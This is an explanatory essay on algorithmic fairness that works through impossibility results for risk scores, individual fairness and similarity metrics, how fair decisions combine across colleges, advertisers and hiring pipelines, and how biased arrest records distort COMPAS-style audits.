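If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are the same for both groups and the first differs. Their false positive rates must therefore differ, unless every flag is correct or the classifier never flags a reoffender.

Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 300 people, and that the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

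| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Correctly flagged | 105 | 63 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 42 |
| Will not reoffend | 150 | 210 |
| False positive rate | 70/150 = 47% | 42/210 = 20% |

The group with the higher base rate has proportionally more reoffenders, so at a fixed FNR it gets more correct flags, and at a fixed PPV it also gets more wrong ones. The group also has proportionally fewer people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is higher. Retraining can't change this while the PPV, the FNR and the base rates stay as they are.

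A legislature could instead insist on equal error rates. If the false positive and false negative rates were both 30% in each group, the classifier would wrongly flag 45 people in the first group and 63 in the second. A flag would then be correct 70% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. Judges who knew this would be tempted to consider a defendant's group when interpreting a flag, which equal predictive value was meant to prevent.

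The identity forces some difference in error rates, but it doesn't require gaps as large as those in the COMPAS figures, which were 21 percentage points for false positives and 20 for false negatives. If COMPAS had kept its predictive values and missed 37% of reoffenders in each group, its overall rate, the false positive rates would have been about 39% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants, a gap about half as large. Catching more white reoffenders at the same predictive value would have required better predictions, though, so it isn't clear that anybody could have built that version from the same questionnaire.

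Chouldechova also calculated how a gap in error rates would affect sentences if flagged defendants got longer ones. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the extra time a flag adds. If a flag added one year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 11 weeks more on average than their white counterparts, even though the scores have about the same predictive value in both groups.

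### The theorem about risk scores

The identity covers yes-or-no predictions, but many programs report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that such scores can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The first condition is calibration. The other two resemble equal error rates: the average score among people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average among people who do not have it.

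The proof is short. In a group with base rate *p*, let *y* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *x* the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to *p*, because at every score the share of people with the outcome matches the score. So

*p* · *y* + (1 − *p*) · *x* = *p*

which rearranges to

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − *y*)

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. But if the base rates differ, so does *p*/(1 − *p*), and then *x* can be the same in both groups only if 1 − *y* is zero. Then *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so everyone who will reoffend gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets zero.

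The equation also shows where the unfairness comes from. An imperfect program gives reoffenders scores below 100%, and calibration requires the missing risk to be added to the scores of other people in the same group. Suppose that reoffenders average 60% in both groups. With a base rate of 50%, the missing risk is spread over an equal number of people, so those who will not reoffend average 40%. With a base rate of 30%, less missing risk is spread over more people, so they average only 17%. The program's uncertainty about who will reoffend therefore raises the scores of people who will not, and raises them more in the first group.

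Neither exception helps much in a courtroom. Nobody can perfectly predict who will reoffend. When base rates are equal, all the conditions can be met, but the proof's example does this by giving everyone the same score, which a judge can't use to distinguish one defendant from another. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates the probabilities herself.

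Each condition can be met on its own, and the method of Hardt and his co-authors achieves equal error rates by not requiring calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. Their result shows only that a better program would not remove the need to choose.

### Tolerating small gaps

Few auditors would call a lender unfair because its error rates were 10.0% in one group and 10.3% in another. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) therefore let the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV each differ slightly between groups, and used a computer to count the combinations of rates that the identity allows, in steps of one percentage point. If no gaps are allowed, combinations exist only where the base rates are equal. Allowing gaps of up to 10 points raised the total from 3,640 to 199,314. With gaps of up to five points,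 they found many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and they report that base rates commonly differ by 10 to 15 points in practice.

The base rates in the COMPAS data differ by 12 points, and the identity still allows PPVs and error rates that each differ by no more than five points between the groups. For example, PPVs could be 65% for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants, with false negative rates of 55% and 50% and false positive rates of about 26% and 22%. But this classifier would miss at least half of the reoffenders in each group, and the questionnaire may not contain enough information to build it.

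This doesn't contradict the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the groups' base rates must approach equality, or the predictions must approach perfection, as the permitted gaps shrink to zero. Five points is far enough from zero to leave room for unequal base rates and imperfect predictions.

Bell and colleagues then looked for suitable selections in five real datasets, covering 16 prediction tasks, and usually found some. When they predicted employment in New York, they could satisfy the constraints by sex or by race however many people they selected. In a Bangladeshi dataset where 90% of women and 45% of men had the outcome, they could do so only by selecting between 5% and 10% of people. For a Ukrainian language exam, where the rates were 4% for female students and 11% for male students, they found no solution that met all their requirements.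 The identity depends on the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), and one rate is two and a half times the other, even though the gap in percentage points is small. In simulations, they also found more suitable selections when base rates were near 50%.

In these experiments, the computer chose the selections using the true outcomes. The results show that a fair selection exists, as Bell and colleagues intended, but not that a lender could find it before anyone has repaid or defaulted. Ordinary training doesn't reliably find one. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) compared several fairness measures on the same models and data, and found that they often led to substantially different conclusions. The conclusions also changed with the cutoff and with how the researchers defined the groups.

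A tolerance also has to be small enough to be acceptable to the people it disadvantages. With equal PPVs and false negative rates, the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate. Among 10,000 defendants in that group who would not have reoffended, a five-point gap means 500 additional wrong flags. Still, allowing a tolerance does answer the claim that the theorem makes every attempt at fairness hopeless. When base rates differ moderately, the gap can be a few percentage points, and people can reasonably decide to accept that.

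### Coins in two rooms

The theorem is worrying only if fairness requires all of the conflicting criteria. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that it does not. He considers eleven criteria and constructs a case in which a plainly fair algorithm violates ten of them.

In his example, everyone receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin carries a label with its true probability of landing heads. The algorithm reads the label, reports that number as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It takes no notice of which room the person is in. Nobody could make better predictions, and it is hard to see who could complain. Now suppose that chance produces these rooms, and that the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

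| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

Demographic parity, equal error rates and equal predictive value all fail, even though the base rates are equal. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 50%, which makes them harder to predict. Only calibration is guaranteed to hold, because the scores are the true probabilities. Hedden concludes that violating the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness but is not in itself unfair.

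This case is fair despite its unequal error rates, which is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal ones. It also gives auditors a reason for caution, since a difference in error rates can come from how predictable the people in each group are rather than from how the algorithm treats them.

Hedden's coin example proves much less about COMPAS, because the rooms have no history and being in room A does not change anyone's coin. Hedden grants that race differs in both respects, since it has been a basis of oppression and influences the features that programs use. A reply to his paper, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system but argues that they remain relevant to most automated decision systems in use and may be necessary for some. That seems right, because a criterion can fail as a general definition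 of fairness and still be a sensible requirement for a bail court.

Calibration alone doesn't guarantee fairness either. Suppose a program gave every Black defendant in the COMPAS data a score of 51% and every white defendant a score of 39%. Each score would match the reoffending rate of the people who received it, so the program would be perfectly calibrated while scoring people only by race. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient, and suggests that fairness may also require an algorithm to ignore group membership and proxies for it. Comparing predictions with outcomes cannot establish that an algorithm does so. Auditors would have to examine how the program works, and avoiding that is one of the main conveniences of statistical criteria.

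### What happens after a flag

Hedden is concerned with predictions, and suggests that when something unfair happens to a person, the fault may lie in the decision that follows the prediction. The defendants in Broward County cared more about whether they were released than about their scores.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) attributes the impossibility to a method he calls formal algorithmic fairness, which examines a decision procedure in isolation. He would replace it with a substantive approach, which uses theories of equality from law and philosophy to assess whether an algorithm promotes justice in practice. He argues that this wider view offers a way out of the impossibility.

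Changing what a flag leads to can change who is harmed. Some risk tools are meant to direct help to people, and Chouldechova gives the example of one that US federal courts use to plan the supervision of offenders. If a high score leads to a treatment programme instead of imprisonment, a false positive means that somebody gets help they didn't need. Few people will feel wronged by that, even if the false positive rates are as unequal as before.

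The criteria still conflict, however. When places are scarce, the people with a complaint are those who needed help and were missed, and it matters again whether the false negative rate is higher in one group. A policy that narrowed the difference in base rates would do more, because it would move the groups towards equal base rates, which is one of the theorem's exceptions. But that could take a generation, and a judge deciding cases today has to take the base rates as they are. Green's argument is a good reason not to treat the choice of criterion as the whole question of fairness, but it doesn't settle which criterion the judge should use in the meantime.

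### Keeping measures that conflict

If no criterion is clearly the right one, a court or lender could keep them all and try to do reasonably well on each. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) recommend this and argue that the inconsistency between the criteria is valuable in itself. They want researchers to work out how much inconsistency is acceptable instead of trying to eliminate it, record whose values each measure represents, and report the measures side by side.

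Part of their case is moral. People mean different things by fairness, so dropping a measure drops somebody's concern. An audit that covered only PPV and the false negative rate would leave out the defendants whom the program wrongly flags. They connect this to *pluralistic alignment*, the view that AI systems should accommodate people's differing values instead of following a single set. They add that a concept such as fairness may have no feature common to all its uses, in which case several imperfect measures will capture more of it than one. These are persuasive reasons to measure everything, and an organization can hide a great deal by reporting only one favourable number.

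They also claim that training a model on conflicting objectives makes it work better on new data, because it stops the model from exploiting the quirks of any one objective. The evidence for this is weaker. In one of their main examples, a model learned to label objects in images and estimate distances at the same time, and did better at both with a method for handling conflicts between the two tasks. Those tasks can interfere with each other during training, but no theorem prevents a model from doing both perfectly. The improvement is therefore little evidence of a similar benefit for criteria that provably exclude one another.

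A compromise between such criteria is still possible. In the two groups of 300, with a false negative rate of 30% in each, equal PPVs produced a 27-point gap in false positive rates, and equal false positive rates produced a 20-point gap in PPV. A designer could instead aim for PPVs of 65% and 55%, which would bring the false positive rates to about 38% and 25%. The gaps would then be 10 points in PPV and about 13 points in false positive rates, smaller than the 20 and 27 points above. Whether that is better than either extreme depends on how much a wrongly flagged defendant's liberty matters compared with a judge's ability to interpret every flag in the same way. Someone with the authority to decide would have to make that judgment before it could be expressed in Dai and Xiao's tolerance bands.

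## Individual fairness and what happens when fair decisions are combined

Statistical criteria compare averages across groups, so they can miss how a lender treats individuals. A lender that refuses the same share of creditworthy applicants in two groups may still refuse one applicant and approve another with almost the same income and debts. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed *individual fairness* to prevent this. It requires that people who are similar for the task at hand get similar chances of each outcome.

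The definition relies on a *similarity metric*, a function *d* that says how far apart two people are for a given task. The distance is 0 if there is no relevant difference between them and 1 if they are as different as possible. Write *p*(*u*) for the chance that person *u* gets the favourable outcome. A decision procedure is individually fair if, for every two people *u* and *v*,

|*p*(*u*) − *p*(*v*)| ≤ *d*(*u*, *v*)

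If Alice has a 60% chance of a loan and the distance between her and Bob is 0.05, his chance must be between 55% and 65%. When there are more than two outcomes, the same limit applies to the probability of every set of outcomes.

A fixed cutoff usually violates the condition. If a lender approves everyone with a credit score of 650 or more, an applicant with 650 is certain to get a loan and one with 649 is certain not to, although the two are nearly identical. To comply, the lender has to raise the chance of approval gradually with the score and use a lottery for applicants with intermediate scores. Two similar applicants may still get different decisions, but their chances of approval were almost equal.

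Individual fairness rules out some abuses that demographic parity allows. Under demographic parity, an employer could interview the required share of minority candidates but deliberately choose weak ones, then cite their results as a reason to stop trying to recruit from the minority. Individual fairness requires that the strongest minority candidates have nearly the same chance of an interview as similar majority candidates.

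A lender can always meet the condition by giving everyone the same chance, but that is of little use to the lender. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the procedure that best serves the lender's goals while satisfying the inequality for every pair of people. Standard optimization methods can find it efficiently.

### Differential privacy as a special case

Individual fairness has the same mathematical form as differential privacy. To see this, compare two people's chances by their ratio instead of their difference. The condition is then that, for every set *S* of outcomes,

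Pr[*M*(*u*) in *S*] ≤ e^*d*(*u*, *v*) · Pr[*M*(*v*) in *S*]

Now let *u* and *v* be datasets instead of people, and let *d* be ε multiplied by the number of records in which they differ. For neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record, *d* is ε and the inequality is the definition of differential privacy. For datasets that differ in *k* records, it gives the weaker guarantee of *k*ε.

Some useful properties of differential privacy carry over to individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertising network that sorts a website's visitors into market segments, and a credit card company that decides which card to offer each segment. If the network assigns the segments fairly, the company's offers will also be fair, provided it uses no other information about the visitors. The same argument applies to processing the output of a differentially private mechanism.

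In differential privacy, the distance between two datasets is simply the number of records in which they differ, so a publisher only has to choose ε. Individual fairness requires a distance for every pair of people, which means about 50 million pairs for 10,000 applicants. Lending, hiring and medical care each need their own metric, and people disagree about what the distances should be.

### Finding a similarity metric

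Dwork and colleagues say the metric should ideally capture who is truly similar to whom, or otherwise society's best approximation of this. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) endorses the aim of imposing the metric from outside, and mentions an alternative by Christina Ilvento that relies on a human arbiter.

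Institutions already use rough metrics, such as credit scores or a combination of test results and grades. But suppose two students have the same test results and one went to a much poorer school. Some people would call them equally qualified, while others would say the student from the poorer school has shown more ability. Dwork and colleagues note that a college could adjust the metric to count the strongest students in a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest students elsewhere. Anyone who opposes affirmative action will oppose that adjustment, so the dispute about fairness becomes a dispute about the metric.

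The metric also determines how differently a fair procedure may treat whole groups. Members of one group can be matched with members of another so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Dwork and colleagues prove that this average is the largest gap in approval rates that individual fairness permits between the two groups. A metric based on credit scores may therefore allow a large gap if one group has much lower scores, while one that corrects for past discrimination may allow hardly any.

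Researchers have tried to reduce the work of building a metric. Dwork and colleagues suggest asking experts about some pairs and using machine learning to estimate other distances. They expect this to work best for people in the same group. Comparisons across groups, which people are most likely to dispute, may need human insight. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers asking a panel to score only a small random sample of pairs. No method based on such a sample can guarantee the condition for everybody, because two people may be identical under the metric even though the panel never scored them as a pair. The paper therefore aims for a weaker guarantee that a sample can support.

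Once people have agreed on a similarity metric, engineers can do much of the remaining work. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes a way to train neural networks with a certificate of individual fairness, and reports provably fair networks for six datasets, including one from COMPAS. The certificate guarantees fairness only as the chosen metric defines it, so a poor metric makes the guarantee less meaningful.

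### Applying to several colleges

Most people are affected by many decisions about them, often made by organizations that do not consult one another. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) examines what happens when decisions that are each fair on their own are combined. One of its examples is college admission, where a student cares most about getting into at least one college.

Suppose the distance between Alice and Bob is 0.1, and that every college admits her with probability 20% and him with probability 10%. Each college is individually fair. If the colleges decide independently, the chances of at least one offer are:

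| Number of applications | Alice | Bob | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 36% | 19% | 17 |
| 6 | 74% | 47% | 27 |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 24 |
| 22 | 99% | 90% | 9 |

The gap exceeds the permitted 10 points from the second application through the 21st. It eventually shrinks because both students become almost certain to get a place, but few people apply to 22 colleges.

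This loss of fairness is at least gradual, because each independent decision can add no more than the original distance to the gap. Two applications can therefore produce a gap of at most 20 points. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, compare this accumulation to how privacy losses add up over many uses. Combining decisions can also do no harm. If every student already has at least an even chance of an offer somewhere, and those chances are fair, adding another fair college that gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the whole system fair.

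Equally qualified students can have very different chances of getting into college if they apply to different numbers of colleges, even when every college treats them the same. If each student has a 20% chance at each college, one who can afford five application fees has a 67% chance of getting at least one place, while one who can afford only one fee has a 20% chance.

Financial aid raises another difficulty because it is a second task with its own metric. Dwork and Ilvento imagine ten equally qualified students who are all admitted. Two can pay for themselves, and the other eight need help with some or all of the fees. The aid office has little money, so it offers everyone full aid with the same probability, say 40%. Each office has treated all ten students alike, but the two who can pay are certain to attend, while the other eight each have a 40% chance.

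### Two adverts for one space

Sometimes one organization's decision prevents another's from taking effect. Suppose a recruiter and a household goods shop both want the only advert space on a website. Alice and Bob are equally suited to the job, so the recruiter bids for each of them with probability 0.5. Alice is more likely to buy household goods, so the shop bids for her with probability 0.8 and for Bob with probability 0.2. The shop pays more, so it wins whenever both bid.

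The recruiter's advert appears only if the recruiter bids and the shop does not. Alice sees it with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, and Bob with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. Bob is four times as likely to see the job advert, although the recruiter treated them identically and the shop had a legitimate reason to distinguish between them.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen with any two tasks, provided that under each metric at least one pair of people is neither identical nor completely different. Some advertisers will be fair separately but unfair together, whatever rule the website uses to break ties. The theorem does not establish how common such advertisers are, but Dwork and Ilvento cite evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied adverts for careers in science and engineering, and found that a campaign intended to be gender-neutral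 reached men and women unevenly because demand for the attention of certain groups was high.

An employer could also exploit the effect to keep women from seeing an advert for a desirable technical job. It could aggressively advertise a second position that suits many women's CVs and has only one opening. The second advert would then displace the first, and each campaign could pass a separate audit.

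### Why a fairness budget does not work

An organization can manage privacy with a budget because the losses from different uses add up. It is possible to derive a similar rule for the two adverts, as long as the advertisers decide independently and the website breaks ties without regard to who the person is. Write *r*(*u*) for the chance that the recruiter bids for person *u*, *s*(*u*) for the chance that the shop does, and *q* for the chance that the shop wins a tie. The job advert reaches *u* with probability *r*(*u*)(1 − *q*·*s*(*u*)). For two people *u* and *v*, the gap is

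|*r*(*u*)(1 − *q*·*s*(*u*)) − *r*(*v*)(1 − *q*·*s*(*v*))|
≤ |*r*(*u*) − *r*(*v*)| · (1 − *q*·*s*(*u*)) + *r*(*v*) · *q* · |*s*(*u*) − *s*(*v*)|
≤ *d*_job(*u*, *v*) + *d*_goods(*u*, *v*)

The first step adds and subtracts *r*(*v*)(1 − *q*·*s*(*u*)). The second uses the fairness of each advertiser and the fact that the other factors are at most 1. So the gap for the job advert never exceeds the sum of the two distances.

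For Alice and Bob, the distance is 0 for the job and, say, 0.6 for household goods. The rule allows a gap of 60 percentage points, and the actual gap is 30. The gap would be 60 if the recruiter always bid for both of them.

It is hard to see why Alice should accept that sum as a standard of fairness. When a hospital adds up values of ε, every term measures how much its publications depend on one person's record. The sum for the adverts combines differences from separate tasks, so a difference in one task allows unequal treatment in another. Alice and Bob are equally suited to the job, so they should be equally likely to hear about it, and her interest in household goods doesn't justify a gap of 60 points or even 30.

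Even this rule fails if the way ties are broken depends on the person. Suppose both advertisers always bid for both people, but the shop wins the tie for Alice and the recruiter wins it for Bob. Bob then always sees the job advert and Alice never does, even though neither advertiser distinguished between them. Real auctions can behave like this because the winner depends on how much each advertiser bids for that person.

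A stricter budget could protect the job advert, but Dwork and Ilvento point out that it would have to hold every advertiser to the smaller of the two distances. The shop could then not distinguish at all between people equally suited to the job, so it could not aim adverts for maternity clothes at pregnant women. Dwork and Ilvento also note that each task would need its own budget, and that an increase in distance that is tolerable for one task may be catastrophic for another. Under composition, unfairness can grow or shrink depending on the tasks, whereas the bound on privacy loss only grows.

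### Drawing lots between advertisers

Dwork and Ilvento's remedy, *RandomizeThenClassify*, removes the competition. For each visitor, the website first picks one advertiser at random, using the same odds every time. Only that advertiser may bid, and if it doesn't, the space stays empty. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, the results for Alice and Bob change as follows.

| | Shop has priority: Alice | Shop has priority: Bob | Lottery: Alice | Lottery: Bob |
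|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the household advert | 80% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Sees the job advert | 10% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Sees no advert | 10% | 40% | 35% | 65% |

Alice and Bob now have the same chance of seeing the job advert. The website can run the procedure alone, and it works with any number of individually fair advertisers, who don't have to share their methods or coordinate with one another.

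With the lottery, however, the website shows a third fewer adverts to these two people. All the lost adverts are the shop's, since the job advert appears as often as before on average. A website that earns money from every advert has little reason to adopt the lottery unless a regulator requires it. Dwork and Ilvento also describe a way for the losing advertiser to adjust its bids instead, but this requires the two advertisers to coordinate.

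### Group criteria under combination

Group fairness criteria don't require a similarity metric, but they can mislead when decisions are combined. Dwork and Ilvento give an example with two groups of students who count as equally qualified under a group criterion. Every student in group B has a 75% chance of admission at each college. In group A, half of the students have a 50% chance and the other half are certain to get in, so the average is also 75%. If every student applies to two colleges, 93.75% of group B get at least one offer, compared with 87.5% of group A.

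The groups started equal and are now unequal, but no two students have moved further apart. For example, the weakest and strongest students in group A began 50 points apart and are now 25 points apart. Dwork and Ilvento regard the failure of the group criterion here as a technicality. Members of group A might reasonably disagree, because they are now twice as likely to end up without a place.

Passing an audit can also be misleading. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and half of the women are mothers. A recruiter wants to reach 40% of each sex, but a shop outbids it for every mother. The recruiter reaches 40 men but only 20 women, so it bids more for women until it reaches 40 of them. The figures by sex are now equal, but the recruiter reaches 80% of the women without children and none of the mothers. It may not be able to detect this, because employers often lack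 data on who is a parent, or the law may bar them from collecting it.

Subgroups can be treated unfairly even without competition. A lender might approve 60% of white women and Black men but only 40% of white men and Black women. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for both sexes and both races. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) explains that individual fairness, including versions based on a similarity metric, has a similar weakness when an auditor checks protected attributes separately. A system can be fair with respect to sex and race separately but unfair with respect to the two together.

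*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) showed that competing firms of the same kind can also produce an unfair market, even when each firm's classifier satisfies a criterion such as equal opportunity. The outcome depends on how closely the firms' decisions are correlated and how much their data overlap. For example, suppose two lenders each approve half of the creditworthy applicants in group A and half in group B. If the lenders' decisions are independent for group A but identical for group B, 75% of creditworthy applicants in group A get at least one loan offer, compared with only 50% in group B.

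Gradwohl and colleagues also found that making one firm fairer can make the market less fair. Suppose the first lender approved 75% of the creditworthy applicants in group B, including everyone the second lender approved. It would fail an audit for favouring group B, even though 75% of the creditworthy applicants in each group would get an offer. If it then corrected this bias by approving only the half that the second lender approved, 50% of the creditworthy applicants in group B would get an offer, compared with 75% in the other group.

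Even one organization can fail when an auditor combines its results over time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) studies *shields*, programs that correct a system's decisions to keep them within a limit on unfairness. The paper gives a family of examples in which decisions that are nearly fair in each period become very unfair in total. One member of that family looks like this:

| | Accepted from group A | Accepted from group B | Gap in percentage points |
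|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 1 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 9 |
| Second period | 89 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 9 |
| Both periods | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80 |

Most of group A applied when places were plentiful, and most of group B applied when they were scarce. If each group had split its applicants evenly between the two periods, its overall rate would have been the average of its two rates, and the total gap could not have exceeded 9 points. An organization that controls acceptances but not applications can't ensure an even split.

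Combinations do not always cause trouble. *The more the merrier* (2025) tested combinations of several fairness methods in credit scoring. In one simulated dataset that the paper examines closely, differences in error rates between groups generally stayed close to zero, and some combinations reduced them. But this was an easy case because the data allowed both high accuracy and high fairness.

### A fixed number of places

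Selecting a fixed number of people also combines decisions, because a place that goes to one applicant is not available to another. If an employer considers candidates in the order they apply and stops when the jobs are filled, people who hear about the vacancies early from friends at the company have an advantage, however fairly the employer judges each person. Dwork and Ilvento solve this by first putting the candidates in random order. The employer then applies a fair procedure to each candidate in turn, and automatically accepts the last few if they are all needed to fill the remaining jobs.

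Shuffling requires a complete list of candidates. Suppose an employer has to fill exactly five jobs, must answer each candidate on the spot and doesn't know how many will come. It has to accept the first five, because there may not be a sixth. A sixth candidate then has no chance, even if she is almost identical to the fifth. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no fair procedure exists when the number of candidates is unknown and their order may be the worst possible.

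Outside requirements can also rule out fairness. Suppose a college has 20 places and needs at least ten students who pay full fees. Only ten applicants can pay, and for each of them there are five equally able applicants who cannot, 50 in all. The college must admit all ten who can pay, which leaves ten places for the other 50. Their average chance is 20%, so some of them have a chance at least 80 percentage points lower than that of an equally able applicant. If the college cannot change its finances or its number of places, no selection procedure can prevent this.

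### Hiring and then promoting

Many organizations select people in stages, and a later decision may depend on who else got through the earlier one. Dwork and colleagues (2020) study such pipelines, using the example of a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. They prove that two stages can be arbitrarily unfair in combination even if each is fair by itself.

Suppose Alice and Bob are equally able, Carol is better than both, and Dan is worse than both. Under the metric, Carol and Dan are each 0.5 away from Alice and Bob. The company tosses a coin to decide whether to hire Carol and Alice or Bob and Dan, so all four have the same chance of a job. It then promotes the better member of the team with probability 75% and the other with probability 25%, which is the largest difference the metric allows. If hired, Alice has a 25% chance of promotion and Bob has a 75% chance.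 An auditor who checks the hiring and then the promotions within each team will find nothing wrong.

A company could arrange this deliberately by placing minority employees with stronger colleagues from the majority. It could also do so with good intentions, for example by giving every minority employee an experienced mentor on the team.

Auditing the whole process as one unit would catch many such cases, but the result depends on whom the auditor counts. If the company hires only 2% of applicants, a 50-point gap in promotion among the people it hires is a one-point gap among all applicants. Averages can also hide differences. Dwork and colleagues compare Danielle, who always receives a job offer with a 70% chance of promotion, with Charlie, who has a 70% chance of an offer that guarantees promotion and a 30% chance of one that rules it out. Both have the same overall chance of promotion,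 but Charlie would know when he received his offer whether he would be promoted, and Danielle would not. Designing the whole process together is also impractical, since companies change their pay policies, and a manager who awards promotions may not know that software screened the applicants.

Dwork and colleagues instead design the first stage to remain fair under a range of later decisions, by requiring that similar people have similar chances of ending up in similar teams. In the example, the company could choose at random among four teams: Carol with Alice, Carol with Bob, Alice with Dan, and Bob with Dan. Alice and Bob would then each have a 50% chance of promotion if hired. This works for any promotion rule under which swapping one team member for a similar person makes little difference, but for some promotion rules no first stage is good enough.

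Whoever designs the hiring stage therefore needs to know something about how the company will treat employees later, even if they don't know the exact rule. Differential privacy doesn't require knowing anything about later releases.

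## What fairness criteria leave out of fairness

Meeting a fairness criterion doesn't guarantee that people are treated fairly, even when one organization makes a single decision about them. An auditor checks the criterion by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, so the check is only as reliable as the records. It also doesn't show whether everyone faced the same standard, how the decision later affected people, or whether anyone should have been making such predictions.

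### Arrests in place of crimes

A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records show only who was arrested again. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call errors in the recorded outcome *label bias* and describe it as "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

Suppose that two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 people in each group reoffend. Police catch 75% of the reoffenders in group A but only 50% in group B, where they patrol less. A program flags 70% of reoffenders in both groups, regardless of whether police later catch them. It also flags some people who don't reoffend.

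| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended and arrested | 210 | 140 |
| Flagged, reoffended but never caught | 70 | 140 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 105 | 60 |
| False positive rate, judged by arrests | 175 of 700 = 25% | 200 of 800 = 25% |
| False positive rate, judged by crimes | 105 of 600 = 17.5% | 60 of 600 = 10% |

The false negative rate is 30% in both groups, whichever way the auditor measures it. An auditor with arrest records would report equal error rates, although the program is 75% more likely to flag a law-abiding person in group A than in group B. She would miss this difference because she would count flagged reoffenders whom police never caught as false positives, and group B has more of them.

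In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this effect for four risk tools, using arrest records from Harris County, Texas. When they matched Black and white people on age, sex and arrest record, the tools scored Black people higher by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range. They then used national surveys of offending and victimization to estimate how often an offence leads to an arrest. For example, if one offence in ten leads to an arrest, 30 arrests imply 300 offences. When they added the missing offences to people's records and matched on those instead, the gap grew to between 4.5% and 11.0%. The exact figures are uncertain because the added offences are synthetic and national arrest rates may not suit one Texas county. But the comparison shows how a tool can look almost unbiased in an audit based on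 arrests.

The problem is probably smaller for violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences matched what victims reported, and they suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead. However, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) points out that most arrests in existing data are for lower-level offences, where the chance of arrest probably differs by race.

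*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports a 12% to 19% gap in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar Black and white people in the COMPAS data, and gives biased arrests as the likely cause. The paper states that its evidence is not conclusive. People who look similar in a dataset may also differ in ways the data doesn't record.

### One threshold, unequal error rates

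Even with accurate records, a judge who holds everyone to the same standard will usually produce different error rates for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a judge who knows each defendant's true risk *r* of committing a violent crime if released. If detaining a defendant does harm *c* and preventing a violent crime does good *b*, she should detain a defendant when *r* · *b* ≥ *c*, which means *r* ≥ *c*/*b*. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would set the threshold at 25% for everybody.

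Suppose 50 of the 100 defendants in group A have a 40% risk of offending and the other 50 have a 10% risk. In group B, only 20 of 100 have a 40% risk, and the other 80 have a 10% risk. A judge detains everyone whose risk is 40%. In group A, she detains 30 of the 75 people who would not have offended, a false positive rate of 40%. In group B, she detains 12 of 84, or 14%. She treats people with the same risk the same way, but the false positive rates differ because they also depend on how many people in each group are far above or below the threshold. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*.

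In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated individual risks from these data and calculated the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates. The court would have to detain Black defendants above a risk of 31% and white defendants above 17%. (Their 2018 text gives these thresholds for the opposite groups, but a lower threshold for Black defendants would widen the gap in false positive rates, and their discussion of who is harmed only makes sense in this order.) The court would then jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. They argue that this could hurt both groups, because the white defendant would be jailed needlessly and the extra crime would fall mainly on Black communities, since most victims of violent crime know their attacker.

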